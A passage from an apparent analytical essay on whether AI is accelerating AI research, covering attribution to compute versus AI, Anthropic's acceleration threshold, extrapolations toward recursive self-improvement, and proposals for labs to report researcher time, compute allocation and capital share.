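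Someone could reply that AI caused the whole doubling, since the company bought the chips because of AI. The two positions lead to different predictions if chips become scarce. On Tadepalli's account, limiting R&D compute would remove much of the acceleration, and he favours regulation that imposes such limits. Checking his account would require yearly figures for Anthropic's R&D compute, to see whether it grew faster than before.

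The distinction also affects Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold of "dramatic acceleration": progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the speed-up plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. METR's estimates support her, but if Tadepalli is right, it seems less plausible that the speed-up is due to AI.

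Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar date for full recursive self-improvement and emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck. However, one doubling of the pace doesn't show that another will follow, because that depends on how much research effort each further gain in capability adds and on whether experiments can keep up.

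### Recording time and spending

Better records from the laboratories would make these estimates much more reliable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each company track its number of researchers, how those researchers spend their time, how it divides its compute, and the capital share of its R&D spending, which is roughly the part that pays for compute and equipment instead of people.

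A rising capital share could be a sign that AI is replacing researchers, but it is easy to misread because compute spending can include agents that do research work. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion on research staff and $8 billion on compute, a capital share of 80%. If $2 billion of the compute runs agents that write code and plan experiments, people and agents together account for 40% of spending, and labour in the economist's sense is twice the payroll. Measuring this would require compute records that separate agents from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend to run models for research.

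Kwa's model predicts that after an eightfold rise in code, researchers would spend 17% of their time coding if the elasticity between code and other work were 0.5, 50% if it were 1 and 83% if it were 2. A few weeks of time records could therefore narrow his estimate, provided that everyone agreed whether supervising an agent counts as coding. Chan and colleagues expect time records to take more effort to collect than headcounts or budgets, and suggest that outside organisations build software to do it.

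A laboratory could measure the elasticity between people and compute directly by giving teams random amounts of both. Since this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A manager might answer 33%, 33% and 100%. The two separate gains of 33% combine to multiply progress by about 1.8, less than the factor of 2 the manager expects from doubling both, so this manager believes that people and compute are complements. Separate gains of 41% would combine to a factor of 2, which implies an elasticity of 1.

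Laboratories may not want rivals to see their answers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially, including the division of compute and the capital share, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals would show whether spending was moving from people to chips, but could hide one laboratory that had automated far more of its research than the rest.
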